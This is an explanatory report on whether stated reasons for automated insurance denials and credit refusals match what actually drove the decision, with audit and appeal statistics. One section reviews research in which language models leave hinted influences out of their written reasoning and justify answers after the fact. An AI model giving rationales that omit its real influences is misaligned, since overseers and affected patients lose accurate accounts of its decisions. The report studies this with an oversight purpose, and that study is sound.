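| Software disclosed | The patient-specific text, followed by: "A program predicted a stay of 17 days. We used this to schedule your review, and the physician saw it." | The same points, as well as the data behind the prediction and its influence on the decision |

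With the boilerplate letter, she or her doctor would have to guess what to send, and might submit the whole medical record and hope the independent reviewer notices the right page. Her therapist could respond to the patient-specific letter in a few sentences, perhaps explaining that she walked fifty feet only once, with someone holding her, and still needs daily therapy to climb the stairs at home.

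The third letter would let her ask for the data staff entered into the program. She might find that a coordinator had recorded her as living with her daughter when she lives alone. She could also ask what had changed medically by day 16, and cite CMS's guidance that an insurer may not end coverage on a prediction alone.

Correcting the prediction would not by itself win her appeal, because the independent reviewer has to decide whether she needs daily skilled care. The extra sentences could distract her from the stronger medical argument, and many patients already find these letters too long. Disclosure might be more useful to regulators and patients' lawyers. If every letter gave the predicted length of stay, they could check how often coverage ended close to the predicted date and whether patients had recovered by then.

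Even the third letter doesn't mention that a supervisor tracks how closely stays match the predictions, and the pressure from that tracking may have influenced the case manager more than the predicted number did. The woman also cannot check how much the prediction mattered to the physician. The insurer could have sent her any of the three letters after making the decision in the same way.

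## Whether a stated reason matches what drove the software's output

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give specific reasons for turning down an applicant. Credit rules are stricter than health coverage rules in requiring those reasons to match what the lender actually used. Lenders often decide with a numerical score. If the score is simple, it is possible to check a stated reason against the calculation behind it, but this is much harder with newer models.

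### What lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they deny credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, explains that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a score must name factors in that score and may not leave out a principal one, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car. If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the record that person reviewed.

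The explanation can still be very short. The lender doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Two of these rules would change denial letters if they applied to health coverage. One bars a lender that has enough data to decide from giving "incomplete application" as its reason for a denial. Under such a rule, an insurer that would deny a request even with the missing therapy notes could not cite their absence as its reason.

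The other rule covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the score neither approves nor rejects an application, and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. Health coverage decisions work similarly when software approves the easy requests and clinicians review the rest. A rule like the one for credit could require the denial letter to include both the clinician's reasons and the factors that kept the software from approving the request.

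### Ranking reasons in an additive score

In an additive score, each factor earns points regardless of the others, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. To rank the reasons for a refusal, the lender picks a reference value for each factor and calculates how many points the applicant lost by falling short of it:

points lost = weight × (reference value − applicant's value)

The CFPB accepts several methods. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants. The hypothetical example below uses a pass mark of 100.

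| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 5 per year | 2 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Years of credit history | 4 per year | 5 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Unused share of credit limit | 1 per percentage point | 30% | 50% | 20 | 52% | 22 |

The applicant scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 points and fails. If the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, the main reason is the low share of unused credit, followed by the short credit history. The main reason becomes the short time in the job, which came last in the first ranking, if the lender uses all applicants instead. Both rankings are accurate, and the lender could choose either one. So even when everyone knows the formula, the "main reason" for a refusal depends partly on which group the lender compares the applicant with.

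Fixing the problem given in a true reason may also not be enough to change the decision. If the applicant raised the unused share to 50%, the score would rise by 20 points to 80, but the lender would still refuse. Someone checking whether a reason is faithful should therefore look at the score as well as the decision.

### When factors interact

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on another, so the models are not additive. Suppose a year in the current job is worth 10 points to a renter but 2 to a homeowner, while a year of credit history is worth 4 to anyone. The applicant rents, and again has two years in the job and five years of credit history.

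The lender could compare this applicant with either of two typical customers. Both have four years in their job and eight years of credit history, but one rents and the other owns a home. To measure each factor's effect, the lender lowers the typical customer's value to the applicant's and leaves the other factors unchanged.

| Reference case | Points lost for job | Points lost for credit history | Main reason |
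|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 2 × 10 = 20 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Job |
| Homeowner | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Credit history |

The ranking reverses even though the two reference cases have the same job and credit history. This could not happen with an additive score, because a given shortfall always lowers an additive score by the same number of points.

The renter is the obvious comparison here, because the applicant rents. But a model may use hundreds of factors, and then no reference customer will match the applicant on all but one. A widely used method called SHAP handles this by averaging a factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors. It produces one ranking of the factors for a given reference group, but a different group can produce a different ranking. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a factsheet from a financial technology research organization,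 describes how lenders can check whether an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it.

An insurer's model could have the same problem. If the ability to walk matters a lot for patients who live alone but little for those who live with family, the insurer could truthfully rank it high or low, depending on the comparison.

### Federal guidance on AI credit refusals in 2026

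The CFPB issued two circulars on how lenders' duty to give reasons applies when they use AI. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that the first barred lenders from using complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said lenders could not rely on the reasons listed in its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused credit.

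The bureau withdrew both circulars on AI in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it was reducing enforcement and wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The bureau argued that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but did not single out the two circulars.

The withdrawal did not remove the underlying duty. FinRegLab's April 2026 factsheet still describes lenders that use machine learning as legally required to explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately. The CFPB did amend Regulation B that month. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. None of the three changes Cooley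 lists concerns the duty to give reasons.

Bank regulators have said little about how to meet that duty with a complex model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on managing model risk that rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents.

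In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

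### Whether language models mention what changed their answer

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. To test whether this text accurately records how the model reached its answer, researchers have planted a cue in the prompt and checked whether the model mentions it.

The best-known test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favored a certain answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the model's reasoning should have mentioned it.

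On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The rate was below 20% in many of the settings tested, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites that figure when summarizing the study.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger, longer or later than another, and then asked the reverse question. Some models answered "yes" both times, though one answer had to be wrong, and gave a plausible argument for each. They found signs of this after-the-fact justification in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

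Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did badly on one test and very well on the other, but the tests measure different failures. In the Anthropic study the model left out an influence, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for arguments that contradicted each other. A denial letter could have either fault, but an omission is harder for a patient to notice.

These models are now old, and later research suggests that no single rate describes how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that it also depends on how the cue reaches the model. If an insurer gave a model a target date, how often the model mentioned it might depend on whether the date was in the insurer's general instructions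 or in the patient's file.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used another method, inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether the rest of its output followed them. If corrupting the steps that supposedly led to an answer doesn't change it, those steps probably didn't produce it. The researchers observed models bypassing their written reasoning, and found that the reasoning's effect on the output depended on how difficult the task was.

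The evaluator METR argued in a 2025 post that written reasoning can be highly informative despite these failures. A model can follow a simple hint, such as a target date, without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out the steps to use a complicated one.

A model's final answer can also differ from the reasoning that precedes it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied this in models that anyone can download. An auditor who reads only the letter a model drafted could miss an influence that appears in the model's reasoning, so insurers should keep both the letter and the reasoning.

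None of these experiments involved coverage decisions, and exam questions are much simpler than a long medical record. Still, the experiments show how to interpret a model's written rationale. Suppose an insurer gives a model the therapy notes of the woman with the broken hip, along with the 17-day prediction, and the model recommends ending coverage. A rationale that mentions the prediction is a good reason to investigate, but the prediction may still have decided the case even if the rationale covers only her walking.

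### One patient, two decisions

A faithful stated reason can also leave out important information, because the software may have received only part of what the doctor knew. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a patient with chest discomfort. An AI tool estimates the probability of five possible causes. The doctor then asks the insurer to cover a CT scan of the blood vessels to rule out the dangerous causes.

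| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, if this is the cause | Contribution to the patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 18% | 15% | 2.70% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and its total is the patient's overall risk, 5.57%. If the insurer covers the scan for anyone whose risk is at least 2%, it should approve the request.

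But the request reaches the insurer with a diagnosis code. If the doctor's office uses the code for the most likely cause, reflux, the insurer's rule uses the risk for people who actually have reflux, which is 0.1%, and denies the scan. The patient is the same in both cases, and so are the AI tool's estimates.

Sending a few more diagnoses may not help. If the request lists only reflux and muscle pain, and the software rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, the calculated risk is still 0.1%. Listing only the three serious causes would raise it to about 18%. Humpherys and Jones suggest also reporting the 30% probability of the unlisted causes. The insurer could then calculate that the risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan without knowing the full list.

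Seeing every probability is also not enough if the coverage rule uses the wrong criterion. Some rules might cover a scan only when a serious cause is more likely than not. The three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%, so such a rule would deny the scan to a patient with about a one-in-eighteen chance of death or cardiac arrest within a month.

If the insurer denied the scan because of the code, it could write, "This scan is not medically necessary for reflux." That explanation would be faithful, since a different code could have led to approval, but it would misleadingly describe the patient, who has only a 52% chance of having reflux. PxDx, Cigna's code-matching system, could produce the same kind of denial. An overseer would have to look at both how the doctor's office chose the code and how the insurer used it to find the problem.

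The numbers in the example are invented. The method assumes that all patients with a given diagnosis face the same risk, and Humpherys and Jones acknowledge that when this is false, the weighted total can be less accurate than a well-chosen label. Doctors' offices would also have to send the probabilities or the total risk with the request, because diagnosis codes can't convey them.

### The change-one-factor test

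The hint experiments work by changing one thing and seeing whether the answer changes. An overseer could test the reason for a denial in the same way:

1. Restore the case as it stood on the day of the decision, with the same inputs, software version and settings.
2. Rerun it unchanged to confirm that the software gives the original result.
3. Change only the factor that the denial notice names, and rerun the case.
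4. Put that factor back, change something the notice does not mention, and rerun it again.

The last step matters because a named factor can have some influence while an unnamed one has much more. Suppose that a language model recommended ending the woman's nursing coverage, and that the notice said she could walk fifty feet with a walker. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the overseer runs each version 100 times. The results might look like this:

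| Version of the case | Runs that recommend ending coverage |
|---|---|
| Original record, predicted stay of 17 days | 92 |
| Same record, but she cannot walk at all | 88 |
| Original record, but a predicted stay of 30 days | 15 |

In this hypothetical result, the prediction made a large difference and her ability to walk made almost none, so the sentence about the walker would not be a faithful explanation.

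Real results could be harder to interpret. If the model had two sufficient grounds for ending coverage, changing only one would leave the result the same, so the overseer would have to change both together. The medical record may also mention her walking in a dozen places. Editing only one of them would create a contradiction, which may itself affect the model's output. If the overseer also changes related facts, such as how much help she needs to reach the toilet, the test no longer isolates walking.

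Some software already does a version of this test. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to help doctors' offices and hospitals understand and prevent denials. Its model, trained on part of a set of 99,079 synthetic claims, estimates the probability of a denial. The system then changes one factor, such as by adding an approved prior authorization, and reports the new probability and whether the predicted outcome changes.

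The system takes about 18 seconds to fully analyze a claim, so the computing is easy. But it tests its own model of denials, not an actual insurer's software. One of the factors it changes is processing time. A long delay might be a sign that a claim is in trouble, not the cause of the denial. If so, faster processing would lower the predicted probability of denial without helping the real claim.

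Campos and colleagues also use "faithfulness" in a narrower sense. They report that 98% of the figures in the system's reports could be traced to the evidence it received. This check helps catch invented numbers, but a report could pass it while leaving out the main cause of a denial.

### The access an overseer would need

An insurer that runs its own software could do the test today, if it has kept the right records. An outsider would need:

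- the exact data the software received, including any instructions to a language model;
- the version of the model that was in use, along with its thresholds and rules;
- permission to run altered cases;
- a log of what the software showed the reviewer, and when.

Patients' right to documents may get them the program's inputs and output, but not a chance to rerun it. The insurer may not have full access either if a vendor owns the model or has since replaced it. Regulators with the power to inspect an insurer's software are in a better position, though they would still need the version used for the denial. They should also test the model itself, because a company can make a model's explanations misleading.

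Humpherys and Jones propose a simpler measure for large numbers of cases. An auditor applies two versions of a rule to the same cases, such as one that uses only the diagnosis code and one that uses all the probabilities, and counts how often the decisions differ. The auditor should count changes from approval to denial separately from changes from denial to approval. The measure doesn't require data on what later happened to the patients. It shows how often the omitted information changes the decision, but not which decision was right.

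Testing the software also covers only part of the process. Rerunning nH Predict with altered facts might give a different number of days, and so a different review date, but it would not show what the doctor would have decided on that date. The overseer cannot ask the same doctor to decide again as if for the first time.

An overseer could instead give other reviewers identical files and randomly vary the prediction they see, much as Liu varied the facts that judges read. If reviewers ended coverage more often after seeing a shorter prediction, the overseer would know that such predictions influence them. The test would not prove that the prediction decided the woman's own case, and it would leave out pressure from supervisors unless the test reviewers worked under the same targets.

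### Whether the stated reason has to be the cause

Insurers could reply that this kind of test measures the wrong thing, because a legal reason only needs to be correct under the rules, however the insurer arrived at it. If the woman no longer needs daily skilled care, the denial is correct, whether the physician noticed this in the therapy notes or went looking for it because day 17 was near.

This argument is strong for a single appeal. It would be odd to pay for care the patient does not need just because a program influenced the denial. The physician may not know the true cause of the decision. If the law required physicians to state what actually persuaded them, many might just write a more elaborate justification.

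The difference between lending and insurance also supports the argument. A lender generally sets its own standards, so often no public rule shows whether a refusal was correct, and the law can require at most an accurate account of what the lender used. A health plan, by contrast, has promised to cover necessary care, so someone else can judge from the records whether its stated reason is right.

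The argument is weaker when the criteria leave room for judgment. Suppose two women are recovering at the same pace, but the software predicts 17 days for one and 30 for the other. The insurer reviews the first woman's case on day 16, finds that she can walk fifty feet, and ends her coverage. It does not review the second woman's case until day 29. The first woman's denial letter may be accurate and defensible, yet she lost almost two weeks of coverage because of a prediction that does not appear in it.

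Some coverage rules also limit what a decision can be based on, such as CMS's guidance against ending coverage on a prediction alone. A letter that contains only correct medical facts cannot show whether the insurer followed that rule, so an auditor has to know what led to the decision.

A true reason that did not cause the denial can also mislead the doctor, as with the missing therapy notes. In credit, the rule against blaming an incomplete application prevents much of this.

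Whether a stated reason must be what caused the denial therefore depends on who is using it. A patient with strong medical evidence is usually better off arguing that the stated reason is wrong, because that can win the appeal. A regulator checking whether a model is shortening nursing stays needs to know what caused the denials, since thousands of letters could each cite a true fact about a patient without revealing that pattern.

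## What appeals, audits and published figures have caught

Few outsiders have had the access needed to rerun an insurer's software, so most of what regulators know about wrongful denials comes from appeals, audits of case files and statistics that insurers publish. An overturn rate, an audit's error rate and a published denial rate measure different things but are easy to confuse.

### Nursing facility denials on appeal

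In June 2026, the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published two reports on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle requests for care after a hospital stay. Both use requests from June 2024 at 19 companies. These companies had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes and similar settings.

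HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers prior authorization requests for admission to nursing facilities. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of these requests, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials. These appeals go to the insurer first, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

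The 95% success rate applies only to the small share of denials that patients appealed. Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21 times. Nobody appealed the other 98. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials.

The share of the 120 denials that were wrong depends mostly on the 98 that nobody tested. If every reversal corrected a mistake, and the insurers were right in the few appeals they rejected, then:

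share of denials that were wrong = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × (share of unappealed denials that were wrong)

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | This share of all denials was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% |

The appeal figures are consistent with every row. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 95%. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, or have nobody to help them. HHS OIG concluded only that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care, and that unappealed denials were a concern.

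### Why a reversal may not mean a mistake

Even 17% may be too high a minimum. KFF points out that a request may at first lack the documents needed to justify the service. For example, a hospital might request a nursing stay without sending the therapy notes, then include them with the appeal. The insurer could be right both to deny the initial request and to approve the appeal, but the case would still count as an overturned denial. If half of the 21 reversals happened this way, the rest would show mistakes in only about 9% of all denials.

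A denial overturned after the provider sends new documents may still have been wrong when it was made. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an earlier audit, describes an insurer that refused a CT scan for a patient with endometrial cancer. The provider appealed with more information and got the scan approved five weeks after the first request. A panel of physicians later found that the original request had contained enough information to justify the scan.

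Insurers may also reverse a denial for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that losing that review hurts the insurer's star rating, a quality score from CMS. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse the denials that patients do appeal. HHS OIG has suggested a more favorable explanation, that insurers check their denials more closely at the first appeal because an independent reviewer could see them next.

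Both explanations could be true at different companies. An insurer that gives in to almost everyone who appeals will have a very high overturn rate, regardless of how good its original decisions were.

### The "90% error rate"

The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege that the tool has a 90% error rate. They base this on their allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, so the figure is an overturn rate. It would be the error rate for all denials only if every reversal corrected a mistake and unappealed denials were wrong just as often.

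The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the software's predictions. nH Predict estimates the length of a stay, so its error is the difference between the predicted days and the days the patient needed. A physician could wrongly end coverage after an accurate prediction, or ignore a bad prediction and decide correctly. Measuring how often the tool caused wrongful denials would require knowing whether each denial was wrong and whether the prediction influenced it.

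HHS OIG's figures for naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, look similar to the lawsuit's. naviHealth processed half of all nursing facility requests in June 2024 and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them.

But these were requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests more than a year earlier. If so, the tool was not used for these requests. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* nevertheless treats the 97% as evidence that contractors' algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong. HHS OIG itself was concerned about whether insurers train and oversee their contractors properly.

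The overturn rate also does little to distinguish naviHealth from other reviewers. NaviHealth issued about 58% of all the denials, since it handled half the requests and denied them at a higher rate than average. If patients appealed its denials about as often as others, the insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the other denials for the overall rate to reach 95%. The cause of such high overturn rates for nursing facilities is therefore not specific to one company or its software.

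naviHealth's higher denial rate is more distinctive. It could reflect stricter reviewers, weaker requests or different instructions from the insurers that hired it. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out why denial rates differ between contractors.

### A pattern that single letters would not reveal

Insurers denied 40% of the requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Medicare's nursing facility benefit covers a short period of daily skilled care after a hospital stay. This differs from the long-term care these residents normally receive, and a resident who breaks a hip may need both.

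LeadingAge, whose members had noticed the problem and asked HHS OIG to look into it, reports the insurers' explanations. Some thought residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy. Others said residents might have conditions, such as severe cognitive impairment, that prevented them from participating meaningfully in daily therapy. LeadingAge suspects the real reason is that the alternatives would cost the insurer less.

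Each explanation could be correct for a particular resident. HHS OIG had to compare thousands of requests to see that insurers were turning down residents almost four times as often as other patients. Residents may be less likely to benefit from therapy, so the comparison does not show how many of those denials were wrong. It can help reviewers decide where to check whether insurers relied on a general assumption about residents instead of assessing each patient.

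### Rehabilitation and long-term hospitals

Insurers denied a far larger share of requests for the two most expensive kinds of care after a hospital stay. They denied 54% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term hospitals, according to KFF's summary of the inspector general's findings. Patients appealed about a third of these denials. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of the appealed denials for rehabilitation hospitals and 36% for long-term hospitals.

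Applying these rates to 1,000 requests of each type gives:

| Outcome | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appealed | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversed by the insurer | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Never appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |

Nursing facility denials had by far the highest overturn rate. But for every 1,000 requests, insurers reversed three to four times as many denials for the two kinds of hospital as for nursing facilities, and left many more patients seeking hospital care with a denial that nobody had reconsidered.

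The three largest insurers denied requests for both long-term and rehabilitation hospitals at higher rates than most of the others. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the AMA, that CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term hospitals. The share of rehabilitation hospital denials that were overturned ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Such a wide range is hard to explain by differences between patients alone. An insurer with a low rate may make better initial decisions or just be less willing to reverse them.

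Even when an appeal succeeds, care is delayed. LeadingAge reports that appeal decisions involving nursing facilities took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Patients typically wait in hospital, where many have to pay a daily charge. HHS OIG warned that the extra days raise the risk of infections and falls. It also cited research linking longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury to less improvement.

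The two reports made five recommendations to CMS. The most important one for oversight is to regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. HHS OIG's project tracking page, *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care*, shows that CMS had not carried out any of them and gives December 7, 2026 as the expected date of the next update.

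### Deciding denied cases again

In its 2022 case-review audit, HHS OIG had independent reviewers decide a random sample of denied cases again, whether or not anyone had appealed. This avoided the main weakness of appeal statistics, which cover only denials that someone appealed.

The auditors asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers for every denial they issued in the first week of June 2019. They drew 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 denials of payment, then removed 70 that were unsuitable, such as duplicate bills. Medical coding specialists checked the remaining 430 against the rules the insurers cited. Physicians also reviewed the 162 cases that raised questions of medical necessity.

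| Result | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Estimated share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Estimated share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

A prior authorization request "met the rules" if traditional Medicare would probably have covered the service. A payment request also had to meet the insurer's billing rules. If the week was typical, the 15 insurers wrongly denied about 85,000 prior authorization requests and 1.5 million payment requests in 2019.

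The method somewhat favored insurers. If the first physician thought a service was unnecessary, the auditors generally accepted the denial. If the physician thought it was necessary, three physicians had to discuss the case and agree before the auditors counted the denial as wrong. The auditors also relied on the records insurers sent and could not check whether others existed.

Insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials within three months, not counting the few they reversed after the auditors asked for the files. Patients and providers did not appeal most of the wrongful denials in the sample, but insurers reversed every one that was appealed.

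The audit also helps show that an overturn rate can be far from the error rate. From 2014 to 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. In 2018, reversals on appeal amounted to about 6% of all prior authorization denials (86,193 of 1.5 million). The audit estimated an error rate of 13% for 2019. The years differ, and the 75% includes payment denials, but using the overturn rate as the error rate would have overestimated it more than fivefold, while counting only the reversals would have missed more than half of the mistakes.

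That relationship may not hold for nursing facilities in 2024. Stays in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals were among the most common services in the wrongful denials the auditors found, so their error rate may be higher than the rate for care in general. The 2019 sample was too small to estimate that rate separately.

### What caused the wrongful denials

Many of the wrongful prior authorization denials happened because insurers applied their own clinical criteria. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer required an X-ray before it would cover an MRI of an injured hand, although an X-ray may not show damaged ligaments.

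HHS OIG could not say whether all these denials broke the rules, because CMS's guidance at the time was too vague about which criteria insurers could add. The 2023 rule addressed this by tying insurers more closely to traditional Medicare's criteria. The 13% figure dates from before that rule, when insurers had more freedom, so the rate may be lower now.

Other insurers asked for documents they did not need. One denied Botox injections for incontinence, saying it lacked information about the patient's previous use of the drug, although that information was already in the file. A doctor who received such a denial could do little except resend the same pages.

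Most of the wrongful payment denials came from staff mistakes or badly programmed claims systems. One system was supposed to send certain bills to staff, who would select the provider's correct taxpayer number. Instead, it selected the wrong number itself, which made a physical therapist appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer found the fault only after the auditors asked about the claim, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

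HHS OIG considered system errors potentially more harmful than individual mistakes because a system keeps producing wrong denials until someone notices. The 163 requests are an example of this, and they also show how auditing a single case can reveal a software fault. But the sample was too small to estimate what share of wrongful denials came from each cause.

### Audits by CMS and reviews for UnitedHealth

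CMS also reviews samples of denials in its regular audits of Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2015, it cited more than half of the contracts it audited for inappropriate denials, according to HHS OIG. But CMS does not calculate what share of the sampled denials were wrong, so its audits cannot show whether the problem is growing or how insurers compare. CMS agreed in 2022 to update its audit instructions, including on insurers' use of their own clinical criteria.

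Its later audits have traced some mistaken denials to specific faults, such as a logic error in a computer system, but they do not measure how common those faults are.

UnitedHealth has also commissioned outside reviews. In one published in December 2025, the business consultancy FTI Consulting examined how the company manages coverage decisions. FTI looked at 62 audits by outside regulators, covering Medicare, Medicaid and commercial plans, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Care Services Management Report and Context*. In its summary, the company calls its decisions "clinically grounded, evidence-based". Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025) reported that the reviews described the company's policies as "robust" but also pointed to continuing problems.

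FTI found no documented corrective action after 9 of the 62 audits, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet. FTI also found that UnitedHealth's quality work on coverage decisions seemed aimed at keeping its accreditation rather than improving the decisions. The company promised to track audit findings and set deadlines for dealing with them. Amina Niasse of Reuters noted that FTI did not evaluate whether the company had complied with the law.

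A second review, published in November 2026, examined how UnitedHealthcare writes its medical policies, including its coverage criteria, and found few faults. It did not examine how the company applies those policies to the more than 48 million people in its plans (Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

The 2022 audit shows how much harm bad criteria can do, but the dispute over nH Predict is about whether staff followed a prediction instead of the criteria. Even fully independent reviewers cannot determine that by examining how the company writes its policies.

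### The figures insurers must publish

Since March 31, 2026, many insurers have had to post their prior authorization figures online each year under CMS-0057-F, the same rule that requires a specific reason for each denial. The main figures are approval and denial rates, decision times and appeal results, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public*.

Insurers do not have to publish how often they gave each reason for a denial, and they combine all services into one denial rate. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied less than 8% of requests overall but 65% of requests for long-term hospitals, which nobody could have worked out from the overall rate.

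KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) adds that there is no way to tell from the figures whether a denial was appropriate. The overturn rates are the closest thing to a measure of quality. KFF's later analysis of the largest insurers found large differences between them in 2025:

| Coverage | Average overturn rate | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Kaiser Permanente, 40% | Centene, over 90% |
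| Medicaid plans run by insurers | 47% | CVS, 22% | UnitedHealth, 81% |
| Marketplace plans | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation, 16% | Centene, 54% |

These averages cover only non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by membership. The 67% therefore does not show that insurers became less willing to reverse Medicare Advantage denials than in 2024, when they reversed more than 80%.

Insurers can publish the percentage of appeals they granted without saying how many they received. UnitedHealth's 81% in Medicaid could represent thousands of patients or a few dozen. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

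Published figures can also seem to conflict. In April 2026, KFF found that UnitedHealthcare's website listed a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage. In August, KFF's analysis put UnitedHealth's denial rate for non-urgent Medicare Advantage requests at 17%. The difference may come from how the company or KFF combined the company's many contracts and types of request, but readers cannot check this without the underlying counts.

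### Complaints and CMS's 2026 guidance

The AMA examined how insurers had published the information for 15 Medicare Advantage contracts. One plan had posted an 832-page list of billing codes with no plain-English explanation. Others had put required information behind a login, given decision times without units, or published mathematically impossible percentages. One acknowledged that readers should not rely on its data. Some left out whole categories of care, including post-hospital care, for which the inspector general found the highest denial rates.

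The AMA has long campaigned against prior authorization, and 15 contracts are a small sample. But CMS accepted several of the AMA's complaints and issued new guidance by August 2026. Insurers may not put the figures behind a password or anywhere people cannot reach by browsing the site normally. They must describe each service in plain language and state the unit for every decision time. A median of less than a day must appear in hours, not as "0 days".

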